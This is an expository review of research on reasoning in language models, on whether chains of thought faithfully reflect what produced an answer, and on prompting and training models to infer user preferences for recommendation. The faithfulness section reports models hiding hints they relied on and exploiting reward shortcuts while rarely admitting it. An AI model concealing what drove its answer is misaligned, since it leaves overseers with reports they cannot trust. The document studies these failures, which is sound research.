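People who argue that models merely match patterns usually assume that humans do something better. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this assumption by giving 46 language models 433 short questions about everyday cause and effect. They compared the results with those of 142 people, who each answered 55 of the questions. In a typical question, there is soup on a table, Ali switches on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup becomes "warmer" or "colder". The correct answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove.

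People answered 71% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored 61%, and its results most resembled people's. Its performance correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, so it struggled with mostly the same kinds of question as people did.

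Both people and models made mistakes that depended on irrelevant details. Most people could work out where the soup must be if it got colder after Ali turned on the stove, but they often failed when the question gave the location and asked for the temperature. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. People were also more accurate about whether a distant city was still north of Ali after he turned around than about whether a painting was (64% versus 58%), though the margins of error overlap.

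Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these errors. The researchers later repeated the questions that each person in a second group had got wrong, and people tended to make the same mistakes again and even wrote justifications for them. But some of the answers are debatable. A reader may reasonably suppose that a story mentions the stove because it heats the soup, and the researchers accept that their questions are somewhat ambiguous.

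Studdiford and Lupyan examined individual attention heads to find out what produced the models' errors. They changed either a word that affects the answer, such as "north" to "south", or one that should not, such as "painting" to "mountain", and measured how much each head's response to the change altered the model's output. Some heads responded mainly to the abstract relation and others mainly to the particular objects. Switching off the heads that responded to particular objects made the model much less like people, while switching off those that responded to the abstract relation had less effect than switching off heads at random.

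This is good evidence that medium-sized models match patterns when they answer such questions. The evidence about people is weaker, because the researchers couldn't switch off parts of anyone's brain and had to infer a shared mechanism from shared mistakes. They also couldn't look inside the strongest models, which resembled people less because they avoided many human errors.

Even so, the study weakens the common argument that a model misled by irrelevant details isn't reasoning, because most of the participants were misled too. It makes more sense to ask how well a system's inferences hold up when the details change. The prompt told the models to reply with only the missing word, so for most of them the experiment doesn't show whether written steps would have helped. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that people use diagrams and pen-and-paper methods for logic and arithmetic, but say they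 know of no evidence that such aids improve everyday reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting seems to follow much the same pattern, with large gains in mathematics and small ones in common sense.

### Planting a hint

A model that reasons well may still give a misleading account of how it got its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. The most common test is to add a hint to the prompt and check whether the chain of thought shows that the model used it.

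Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they rearranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but justified their answers without mentioning the pattern.

*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful way to score such a test. The researchers take questions that the model answers correctly by itself, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and count how often the model switches to it. The score is

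$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose chain admits the hint's influence}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly, switches to the hinted answer on 50 of them, and mentions the hint's influence in 20 of those chains. Its score is 20/50, or 40%. The other 150 don't count because the hint had no visible effect on the answers. The researchers also use open-ended questions, since a model could pick the hinted option by chance on a multiple-choice question.

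In an early test, reasoning models usually did not mention the hints they used to reach their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint gave an easy way to earn reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

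*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each kind. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, a little over a quarter of those with a hint. The share of these changed answers for which the chain mentioned the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

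The type of hint also made a large difference. Models acknowledged following a user's suggested answer in 53.9% of cases, but only 35.5% when the hint made the answer look like one the model had already given. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the results also vary with where and how the model receives a cue about someone's preference.

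The scores depend heavily on who or what reads the chains, so the range of 39.7% to 89.9% does not by itself show that newer models are much more honest than those of 2025. When Young graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that suggested a user's opinion, two of the graders agreed hardly more often than by chance. Comparisons between models in one study are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

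Reasoning models write their chain of thought separately from the answer they show the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the chain. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

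Unfaithful chains of thought also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a test in which researchers asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. Some leading models answered yes to both and gave reasons each time. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and a tendency to say yes would explain both answers better than the stated reasons do.

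A chain can still be useful when a model scores low on a hint test. A model can easily use a hint, such as an answer suggested by a professor, without mentioning it, because copying an answer takes no working. It is harder to leave out steps that the model needs for a difficult calculation. Researchers at the evaluation group METR argued in 2025 that a chain may be highly informative even if it is unfaithful by the usual measures. "Would this change your answer?" offers some support for this. The study checked which explanations of a small Qwen model's behaviour held up in experiments, then measured how well a judge who saw only the transcript could pick out the true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.81 when the model answered without reasoning and 0.87 when the transcript included its chain.

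### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Another way to test faithfulness is to change the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut chains short and made the model answer from what was left, added mistakes to the steps, or reworded the steps. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably didn't need the chain to reach it.

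The models relied heavily on their written steps for some tasks and mostly ignored them for others. Larger models tended to rely on the steps less, probably because they could answer more of the questions without them. This fits the filler experiments by He and colleagues, in which models needed their steps for hard mathematics.

If a model corrects an inserted mistake, its answer stays the same, and this test makes the chain look unfaithful even though the model took the mistaken step into account. A chain can also pass this test but fail the hint test. For example, a hint might lead the model to start from an assumption that supports the hinted answer, with each later step following from the one before. Changing a step would then change the answer, but the chain would still not mention that the hint led to the assumption. Young cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank that found different measures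 of faithfulness gave different results on the same data, so a faithfulness percentage means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

Developers can also train models to give answers that depend on their written steps. "CRoS" uses scrambled copies of chains to reward this dependence, and reports that doing so improved both accuracy and faithfulness.

### Useful chains and faithful ones

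Suppose a model has to count the crime novels among a customer's twelve purchases, and the prompt mentions that a colleague counted seven. The model would otherwise have answered six, but now it counts a borderline thriller as a crime novel, lists seven titles and answers seven, without mentioning the colleague. The list is useful because anyone can check each title and decide whether the thriller belongs, but it is unfaithful because it omits the colleague's count, which led the model to include the thriller.

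A faithful chain can still be wrong. Suppose a model has to find the price of three tickets at £12 each plus a £5 booking fee. It writes that 3 × 12 = 38 and 38 + 5 = 43, and answers £43. If someone changes the 38 to 36 and lets the model continue, it answers £41. The chain is faithful because it produced the answer, and this makes the mistake easy to find and correct.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness. If a model correctly predicts a customer's next purchase, that is little reason to believe that the preference it wrote down beforehand influenced the prediction.

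## Prompting a model to describe a user's interests

The simplest way to infer someone's preferences with a language model is to put their interaction history in a prompt and ask for a description of their interests. This takes no training on recommendation data. If the model then uses the description to predict the person's next choice, the description serves as a chain of thought. It could help by naming a taste that connects past choices with future ones, just as writing "Paris" helps a model answer a question about the climate of France's capital.

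### A film history in four steps

Suppose an invented user, Maya, has watched five films. A program first turns her history into text and adds an instruction:

> This person watched the following films in this order and rated them out of 5: Apollo 13 (5), The Martian (5), Frozen (3), Gravity (4), Hidden Figures (5). Describe this person's preferences in a short paragraph.

In the second step, the model writes the description. It might write that Maya likes realistic space dramas in which capable people solve problems under pressure, and that she also enjoys animated family musicals. Four films support the claim about space dramas. The claim about musicals is based on one film with a middling rating, and it is wrong because Maya put on *Frozen* for her niece. The model had no information about the niece, but it could have written that the evidence for musicals was thin.

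In the third step, the model describes the candidate films from Maya's point of view. The prompt might read, "You are the person described above. Write one line about each of these films." For *The Imitation Game*, a drama about wartime codebreakers, the model might write "clever people working against the clock, though not in space". It might call *First Man* "a realistic story about the first Moon landing", *Moana* "a cheerful musical like Frozen" and *Alien* "set in space, but more horror than science".

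The last instruction in the prompt is to rank the four films by how likely this person is to watch them next. The model ranks *First Man* first, followed by *Moana*, *The Imitation Game* and *Alien*. If Maya watches *The Imitation Game*, the prediction adds 0.5 to the NDCG total. Without the sentence about musicals, *Moana* would probably have dropped to last and *The Imitation Game* would have come second, which would have added about 0.63. Recall@3 would be the same in both cases, so it would not reveal the mistake.

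Most published systems use prompting for only some of these steps and train a separate model for the rest.

### Sorting the history first

A user's history may contain hundreds of items on unrelated subjects. In a survey by Christakopoulou and colleagues, about three in ten people reported exploring four or more interests in a single session. Their 2023 system at Google therefore sorts each user's history into groups before a language model describes the user's interests. It represents each item by weighted words and phrases from sources such as its title and the searches that led people to it. The system then goes through the history in order and adds each item to the most similar group, or starts a new group if none is similar enough.

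To test the sorting, the team mixed pairs of playlists that people had made and tried to separate them again. The method had a recall of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the better of two methods that used the same clusters for everyone. A language model then named each group from its titles. It wrote better names when given one group at a time than when given the whole history. With five worked examples in the prompt, the names scored 43.3 for similarity in meaning to names written by experts, compared with 31.7 for an instruction alone.

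The team made one early check of whether the names could improve recommendations. For about a hundred users, the platform's existing recommendations covered 10% of their interests the next day, while searching the platform for the names covered 25%. However, an interest counted as covered if the recommendations shared enough of its key terms, which favors searching for the interest's own name. The team had not yet tested the idea with live users.

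In *CoT4Rec*, Yue, Yin and colleagues (2025) use clustering to choose worked examples for the prompt. They cut each user's history into overlapping fragments of five items, group the fragments from all users into six clusters and take the most typical fragment from each. GPT-3.5 describes the preferences behind these six fragments, and the descriptions serve as examples in the prompt for every other fragment. They also fine-tune one small model to write such descriptions and another to recommend items from the history and the description together.

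The system beat the best of nine earlier recommenders by 2.2% to 12.2% on two sets of film ratings and two sets of Amazon reviews. The largest gain was on Amazon films, where Recall@10 rose from 0.689 to 0.773. These scores are high because the recommender only had to pick the correct item from among 100 random ones.

Comparing versions of the same system is a better test of the descriptions, because the rest of the design stays the same. The table shows Recall@10 for the full system and for versions with simpler descriptions or none.

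| Description given to the recommender | MovieLens (943 users) | Amazon electronics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.699 | 0.586 |
| Written from an instruction alone | 0.700 | 0.615 |
| Written with randomly chosen examples | 0.719 | 0.629 |
| Written with examples from the clusters | 0.730 | 0.635 |

On MovieLens, descriptions written from an instruction alone helped about one more user out of 943 than no description. They helped more on the electronics dataset. On both datasets, most of the benefit of examples came from including any at all, and clustering added a little more.

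Yue and colleagues also show a case in which the system correctly predicted *Doctor Zhivago*. The user had watched several romantic films and, most recently, *The Last of the Mohicans*, from which the model inferred a new taste for war films. The same kind of inference from a single film was wrong in the *Frozen* case, and one success doesn't show how often such inferences are right.

### Keeping the user's tastes separate from the items

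*Improving LLM-powered Recommendations with Personalized Information* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the user and the items in separate steps, because people can see the same item differently. Its system, CoT-Rec, goes through the user's history in overlapping batches, from oldest to newest. The model summarises the interests in each batch and uses the summary to update a running description of the user's long-term preferences. This is meant to help the model follow the order of events, which language models often handle poorly in a long list.

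The model first writes a neutral description of an item. It then plays the part of the user, writes a review, and extracts a few key terms from the review. The terms for the same restaurant can therefore differ between users with different histories.

CoT-Rec uses these texts in two stages. First, SASRec, the small network introduced earlier, receives the descriptions as vectors, as part of its input, and picks ten candidates from the whole catalogue. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then ranks the candidates, using a prompt that includes the user's preferences and the key terms. The team tested both stages on news, food products and Yelp businesses.

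The descriptions improved the choice of candidates. On Yelp, Recall@10 rose from 0.0297 for ordinary SASRec to 0.0348 for the full version. Some of that gain came from the neutral item descriptions, which raised the score to 0.0313 without any information about preferences. Adding the preferences brought a further relative gain of 11% on Yelp, 5% on food and 4% on news. Giving SASRec a random starting vector for each user did not produce these gains, so the content of the descriptions seems to have mattered.

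The same information barely improved the accuracy of the final ranking. With the improved candidates, NDCG@10 rose from 0.0837 to 0.0840 on news, from 0.0176 to 0.0177 on food and from 0.0172 to 0.0174 on Yelp. It did make the ranking depend less on the order of the candidates in the prompt. When the researchers moved the correct item through every position in the list, its predicted rank varied 13% to 28% less. This stability is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model understood the users better.

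### Probabilities instead of a paragraph

A paragraph about someone's tastes rarely makes clear how strong each preference is. *Frozen* might deserve a mention in Maya's description, but not with the same weight as the space dramas. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *PET*, have the model produce a probability for each of a fixed set of categories, such as film genres. They ask the fine-tuned model a yes-or-no question about each category and read the score *s* that it gives to "yes" before it writes anything. With *K* categories, the probability of category *i* is

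$$\hat{\theta}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

If Maya's scores were 2 for space dramas, 1 for animated musicals and 0 for horror, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. A faster version gives each category a letter and reads all the scores in one pass. Both versions of PET produce a readable statement of preferences without a chain of thought.

The researchers trained the model to match the share of a user's later choices that fell in each category. On MovieLens, which has 19 genres, it ranked the genres of users' later viewing with an NDCG@10 of 0.863. This was 55% higher than the score of a model with the same training that wrote out a ranked list, and 20% higher than that of a specialised ranking model with no extra training on this data.

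On 26 broad categories of Yelp business, the yes-or-no questions scored 0.915 and the written list scored 0.330. Much of this gap probably reflects trouble with the task format, because the model that wrote lists almost never put the right category first, and the faster version of PET scored only 0.163. On a short-video platform, PET scored 0.197 (NDCG@20) for less popular categories among very active users, compared with 0.024 for the platform's ranking model. Zhang and colleagues present PET as a complement to that model, which its developers had optimised for popular content.

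The paper also proves that PET's ranking is the best possible, but the proof assumes that the model's scores already put the categories in the right order on average, which is most of what needs to be shown. All these results also concern categories, so knowing that Maya will probably choose a drama doesn't show which of thousands of dramas she would choose.

### What a shopper passed over

In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) work backwards from a choice to the beliefs that could explain it. Their data are records of Amazon shopping sessions that include the content of each page, so the model has information about what else the shopper could have clicked on. A purchase is better evidence of someone's preferences when the alternatives are known.

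The method has five stages, and all but the fourth use Claude Opus 4.6:

1. It turns each click or search into a plain sentence.
2. It works out from the page which options the shopper could see, and how relevant each was.
3. It proposes several beliefs that would explain each choice, citing the chosen option and a rejected one, and then does the same for the whole session.
4. It removes near-duplicates and keeps up to 50 varied beliefs.
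5. It combines these into seven competing portraits of the shopper.

There are competing descriptions of the user because a single choice has many possible explanations. When one shopper picked "Cashmere Vanilla (Tassel Ceramic)" from eight scents and designs, the model inferred that this person "values subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony", but the shopper may just like vanilla.

In one test, the model predicted which of 11 product categories each of 27 people would shop for in later sessions. The researchers also gave the same model the same sessions with simpler prompts. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of predicted categories that were correct with the share of actual categories that the model predicted.

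| Method | F1 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Summary of the sessions, then prediction | 0.562 | 0.636 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 0.567 | 0.658 |
| Backward inference | 0.567 | 0.701 |

This is a rare direct comparison on preference data, and written steps clearly helped. The more elaborate method ordered its predictions better than chain-of-thought prompting did, but it did not improve F1. It put at least one correct category in the top three for all 27 people. Chain-of-thought prompting did so for 24, and so did naming the most popular categories for everyone. With so few people, these differences could easily change in a larger test.

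The researchers also compared the portraits with personality questionnaires that 46 shoppers had filled in. When the model relied on one portrait, its estimates were off by an average of 0.945 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.836 for published population averages. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stereotyping, such as treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. Combining seven portraits reduced the error to 0.762. However, the combined method moves its estimates towards the population average when the evidence is weak, which probably explains part of the gain. Its average correlation with the questionnaires was only 0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero.

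Building the portraits took about 622 calls to the model and cost $79 per person. The researchers did not try to make the process efficient, and most of the cost came from reading web pages, so a practical version could be much cheaper.

### Which prompts improve a ranking

Each of these systems changes several things at once. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka, 2025) isolated the effect of the prompt by comparing 23 kinds of prompt on eight datasets and 12 models. Five of the datasets each covered a different type of Amazon product, and the other three covered news, recipes and local businesses. For each of 1,600 users, the model was given the user's history and ranked ten items, including the one the user chose next. A random order would give an NDCG@3 of about 0.21.

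The researchers used five cheaper models for the main comparison. The table gives NDCG@3 for the three that did best with the plain prompt, a request for a ranking without an explanation.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.458 | 0.439 | 0.432 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.458 | 0.439 | 0.428 |
| Describe the user first | 0.466 | 0.467 | 0.453 |
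| Rephrase and expand the task | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.445 |
| Consider the underlying principles | 0.476 | 0.481 | 0.460 |
| Observe, infer tastes, check items | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.369 |
| Pretend to be the user | 0.408 | 0.447 | 0.411 |

The standard step-by-step instruction made no difference, but some more specific instructions helped. For two of the models, the most successful instruction was to observe the user's history, infer the user's tastes and check individual items against those tastes. This is also chain-of-thought prompting, so the results suggest that written steps can help with recommendation, but that the prompt has to say what the steps should be about.

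That prompt failed with GPT-4o-mini because the model listed three items or fewer in more than a fifth of cases, and the researchers had to put the rest in random order. Across all the models and datasets, they found statistically reliable gains for three prompts: this one, rephrasing the task and considering the underlying principles.

Asking the model to describe the user first, which is closest to the second step of the film example, brought small gains. These were statistically significant overall for Llama and GPT-4o-mini but not for GPT-4.1-mini, and the same prompt significantly lowered the score of Amazon's Nova Lite. Asking the model to pretend to be the user reduced accuracy for most models. This doesn't directly contradict CoT-Rec, which uses role-play to describe items, not rank them, but it is a reason to test CoT-Rec's role-play step separately.

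With stronger models, the plain prompt usually did about as well as the alternatives. On a smaller sample of 160 users, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.621 with the plain prompt and between 0.609 and 0.628 with the three best prompts. When the researchers switched on its thinking mode, which makes it write a long chain of thought before answering, the score fell to 0.555 and the cost doubled. Kusano and colleagues suggest that the model was overthinking but did not examine what went wrong. With 160 users, chance may account for part of the drop. Another reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, did better, scoring 0.612.

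### Newer models and realistic candidates

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison in full on the leading models of late 2026. The closest study, *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026), tested three kinds of prompt on models including DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026. Wang also changed the test. Kusano and colleagues always put the correct item among the candidates, but a real service has to find candidates in its whole catalogue and often misses the right one.

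If a model can only reorder the items it receives, it can't recover one that is missing. When each user has one hidden item, this sets a limit on the average score:

$$\text{NDCG@}k \le \text{Recall@}|W|$$

where |*W*| is the number of candidates the model sees. On Amazon films, a list of 100 candidates contained the right one for 2.95% of users, so even a perfect ranking of that list would have an NDCG@10 of only 0.0295. On the three main Amazon datasets, scores were 92% to 95% lower with realistic candidates than with the correct item planted among them.

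Under these conditions, the choice of prompt made no significant difference. No language model significantly beat collaborative filtering, the traditional method of recommending what people with similar histories chose. DeepSeek V4-Pro in thinking mode did 43% worse than collaborative filtering on films and cost about 37 times as much to run as it did without thinking. This result agrees with the one for Claude, but the 43% is imprecise because Wang tested 500 users, and only about 15 of them (2.95%) would have had the right film among their candidates.

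The comparison also favours collaborative filtering, which learns from many users' choices, while a prompted model usually sees only one person's history. When Wang also gave the models the traditional system's ranks and scores, their results improved, but mainly because they followed its order more closely. Wang does not extend the conclusion to commercial services, which may find better candidates and have more information about each item.

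### Descriptions to read and descriptions to rank with

Users can read and correct a text profile of their preferences. For example, they could delete a wrongly inferred dislike or add an interest in horror films (*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, 2026). According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies have found text profiles about as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate, but their main intended benefit is that users can see and check them.

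The evidence for this use has to come from users. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that shows Instagram users a list of their inferred interests and lets them add or remove entries. In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. These ratings can't show which interests are missing from the list or whether the recommendations use it.

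Guo and colleagues therefore tested the effect of edits separately. They measured the share of newly added interests that led to a matching video the same day, and removed parts of the system one after another for randomly chosen users. Removing the part that searches for videos on the new interest lowered that share by 13.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that people can steer their recommendations by editing the list, but it doesn't show that the inferred descriptions improve the system's predictions of what people will choose.

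To find out whether a description helps with prediction, researchers need to compare the same ranking model with and without it, using the same user history. The tests of CoT-Rec and CoT4Rec come close to this. A description can seem accurate to the user without improving recommendations, or the reverse. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well people thought a profile represented them and how well it worked for recommendation.

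For example, "likes realistic dramas about space" is an accurate description of Maya, but it may add nothing to a ranking model that already has the titles as input. "Enjoys animated family musicals" is wrong, and she would delete it at once, but it could improve the prediction of what she plays next if her niece visits every Saturday.

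## Training a model to reason from past behaviour to the next choice

Platforms record what people went on to choose, so training can give a model feedback that prompting does not, on whether its description of a user led to the right item. But training usually changes several things at once. The model learns from new data about items and users, imitates written rationales, and is rewarded for reasoning chains that end in good predictions. A higher score could come from any of these.

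### The four stages

*OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a full version of this training at the video platform Kuaishou. The training has four parts, the first two of which run together.

The first part teaches the model what semantic IDs stand for, partly by having it describe items from their codes. Liu and colleagues add 24,576 code tokens to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first train only the vectors for these new tokens, then the whole model. They also mix in ordinary text so that the model keeps its general language ability.

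The second part is next-item prediction without any reasoning. The input is the interaction history *H* and the output is the next item's codes, *s*₁ to *s_L*. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{item}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(s_j \mid H, s_{<j})$$

where *s*₍<ⱼ₎ means the codes before the *j*th. Suppose Maya, the viewer in the earlier film example, watches *The Imitation Game* next, and the model gives its three codes probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The model then has a 1% chance of writing the whole ID correctly, and the loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6.

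The third part puts a rationale between the history and the item. For a rationale with tokens *r*₁ to *r_M*, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log P(r_i \mid H, r_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(s_j \mid H, r, s_{<j})$$

If the rationale has 100 tokens and the item has three codes, only three of the 103 terms in the loss concern the item. A model can therefore reduce the loss a good deal by learning the style of the rationales, even if it does not get better at predicting the item.

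The last part is reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares several chains for the same user. Few chains lead to exactly the right item, so a reward for exact hits would usually be zero for the whole group, and the model would learn nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore give partial credit. After each chain, the model lists its most probable items, and the reward is the most codes any listed item shares with the true item in the same positions. If the true item is (10, 21, 35) and the list contains (10, 21, 40) and (10, 23, 32), the reward is 2.

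### Rationales written with hindsight

Few people write down why they chose something, so another language model, called the teacher, usually writes the rationales. The teacher may be given only the user's history, or also the user's next choice. From Maya's history alone, it might write that she likes realistic dramas about space. If it is also given her next choice, *The Imitation Game*, it might write that she likes stories about brilliant people working under pressure, and cite *Apollo 13* and *Hidden Figures*. The second description is sharper, but the trained model has to produce it without being given her next choice.

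A teacher model can also find support for almost any outcome. Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) showed this with Netflix viewing records in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*. They gave a capable model a viewer's history and a row of recommended titles, and had it write one argument that the viewer would play something and another that the viewer would skip the row. After they removed pairs of arguments with invented or distorted facts, 960 of 1,246 pairs remained. In one of these, the argument for playing cited the viewer's recent light-hearted films, and the argument for skipping cited a longer record of intense dramas. The viewer skipped the row, but the history alone did not show which argument was right.

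Developers use the known next choice in different ways. Liu and colleagues pick the past items most relevant to each user's next choice, have the model explain the choice from those items, and then train it to write the same explanation from the full history. *Reason-to-Recommend* (Zhao, Xu and Li, 2025) includes the correct answer in the teacher model's prompt, with an instruction to "pretend to reason step by step" without the answer.

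*Reason4Rec* (Fang, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether such rationales help. In its task, called deliberative recommendation, the model reasons about a user's preferences before it predicts a rating from 1 to 5. One step summarises the likes and dislikes in the user's past reviews, a second explains why the user might like or dislike a new item, and a third predicts the rating.

Without the second step, the average error on Amazon music was 0.553 stars. Training that step on the user's actual review of the new item raised the error to 0.583. Training it on reasons that ChatGPT inferred from the review gave an error of 0.572, and training it on reasons inferred from the history alone gave 0.564. All three versions also increased the error for books.

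Fang and colleagues suggest that a review can reveal preferences that the history doesn't contain. In one of their examples, a user praises a book of shoulder exercises because it relieved the pain of a torn ligament. One model summarised the same user's earlier reading as mysteries, thrillers, fantasy and horror. Training on a reason taken from that review would teach a model to mention injuries it can't infer from the history.

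Only filtered reasons reduced the error, to 0.544 on music. To filter them, the team trained a separate model to guess ratings from reviews, and kept a reason if the model's guess from it was nearly as accurate as its guess from the real review. The teacher still received the true rating as a hint when its first attempt failed, so reasons written with hindsight could still be useful. But the improvement over using no reasons was only 1.6% on music and 3.1% on books.

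### Combining both kinds of rationale

*P3Rec* (Chen, Lu and Cheng, 2026) uses both kinds of rationale to train a small recommender. For each user, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model writes one description from up to eight recent purchases and another from the same purchases plus the next one.

One shopper had bought a doll-feeding set, a learning pad, a toy drum set, Play-Doh and a toy broom. The description based only on this history mentioned imaginative, educational and creative play. The shopper next bought a set of toy dishes, and the description written with knowledge of that purchase focused on kitchen-themed pretend play and gave less emphasis to the learning pad and drums.

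A text encoder turns each description into a vector, and a second encoder, fine-tuned on purchase data, does the same for the purchase history. The small recommender combines the history vector with the history-only description into one user vector, *q_u*. Training then pulls this vector towards the hindsight description, *p_u*ᴼ, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \lVert q_u - p_u^{O} \rVert^2$$

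where 𝒰 is the set of users. In a second phase, the recommender learns to place each user's vector closer to the item they chose next than to 99 random items. When it makes a recommendation, it uses the history and the history-only description, which Gemma has written in advance. It doesn't need the hindsight description, and it writes no text of its own.

The system ranked the shopper's toy dishes 348th among nearly 12,000 toys when it used the history-only description, 200th when it used the hindsight description, and 39th when it used both. The improvement is large, but 39th place still counts as a miss for Recall@10. The table gives Recall@10 for all users in three Amazon categories.

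| Version | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both descriptions | 0.0540 | 0.1016 | 0.1134 |
| History-only description | 0.0514 | 0.0990 | 0.1094 |
| Hindsight description | 0.0503 | 0.0935 | 0.1075 |
| Neither description | 0.0491 | 0.0945 | 0.1068 |
| Both, but no purchase-history vector | 0.0387 | 0.0750 | 0.0803 |

Together, the descriptions put the right product in the top ten for five to seven more users in every thousand. The purchase-history vector contributed three to five times as much. The hindsight description had almost no effect on its own and lowered the score on beauty products, but it helped when the recommender also had the history-only description. This may be because the recommender can imitate the hindsight text only if its input already contains something similar.

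It is less clear that the reasoning in the hindsight text matters. The text names the next purchase, so it would give the recommender information about the correct answer even without any reasoning. Chen and colleagues could test this by replacing the hindsight text with the next item's ordinary product description. If the scores stayed the same, the gain would come from the added item information. They could also swap the history-only descriptions between users to test whether each description needs to be about the right person.

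### Reasoning compared with data about other users

*Reason-to-Recommend* adds another source of information, called interaction chains. A chain might start with Maya's rating of *Gravity*, go to another viewer who rated it, then to that viewer's rating of *Hidden Figures*, and end with Maya's rating of *Hidden Figures*. The teacher writes a step-by-step explanation of the last rating. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 examples with these explanations, then used 500 more for reinforcement learning.

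In the test, the model ranked 20 items, one of which the user had chosen next. The table shows how often it put that item first (Hit@1). Guessing would give 0.05.

| Version | MovieLens | Amazon books | Amazon electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, full prompt | 0.230 | 0.366 | 0.192 |
| Untrained, no reasoning chain | 0.186 | 0.278 | 0.172 |
| Untrained, no interaction chains | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
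| Fine-tuning only | 0.320 | 0.528 | 0.436 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.156 | 0.248 | 0.112 |
| Both kinds of training | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.460 |

The reasoning chain helped the untrained model on all three datasets, but the interaction chains helped more. Without the interaction chains, the score on the electronics dataset fell almost to the level of guessing. These chains contain other people's ratings, the kind of information collaborative filtering uses. Much of the benefit therefore comes from data that a prompted model usually lacks.

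Fine-tuning brought the largest gains, but its 500 examples contained correct ratings as well as rationales. To find out which of the two helped, the researchers would need to fine-tune the same model on the same examples without the rationales. SASRec, which uses no text or written reasoning, scored 0.380 on MovieLens, not far below the fully trained model's 0.404.

The reward also includes points for writing steps. A chain earns up to 1 point for having at least four steps and up to 2 points for ranking the true item highly. A four-step chain that ranks the true item eleventh still earns 1 point, so the model would learn to write several steps whether or not they improved its predictions.

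### How much the reward contributes

In Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Think before Recommendation*, a system called RecZero learns without any teacher. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model describes the user, describes the item, considers how well they match and predicts a rating. For a true rating *y* and a prediction *ŷ*, the main part of its reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{4}$$

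since a prediction on a scale from 1 to 5 can be wrong by at most 4. Predicting 3.6 for a true rating of 4 earns 0.9. The model gains another 0.5 points for using the required format and loses 0.5 for breaking it.

RecZero had an average error of 0.427 stars on Amazon music, compared with 0.535 for Reason4Rec. On books and Yelp businesses, it also had a lower average error but did slightly worse on root mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Part of its advantage may therefore come from training directly on the measure that the test uses.

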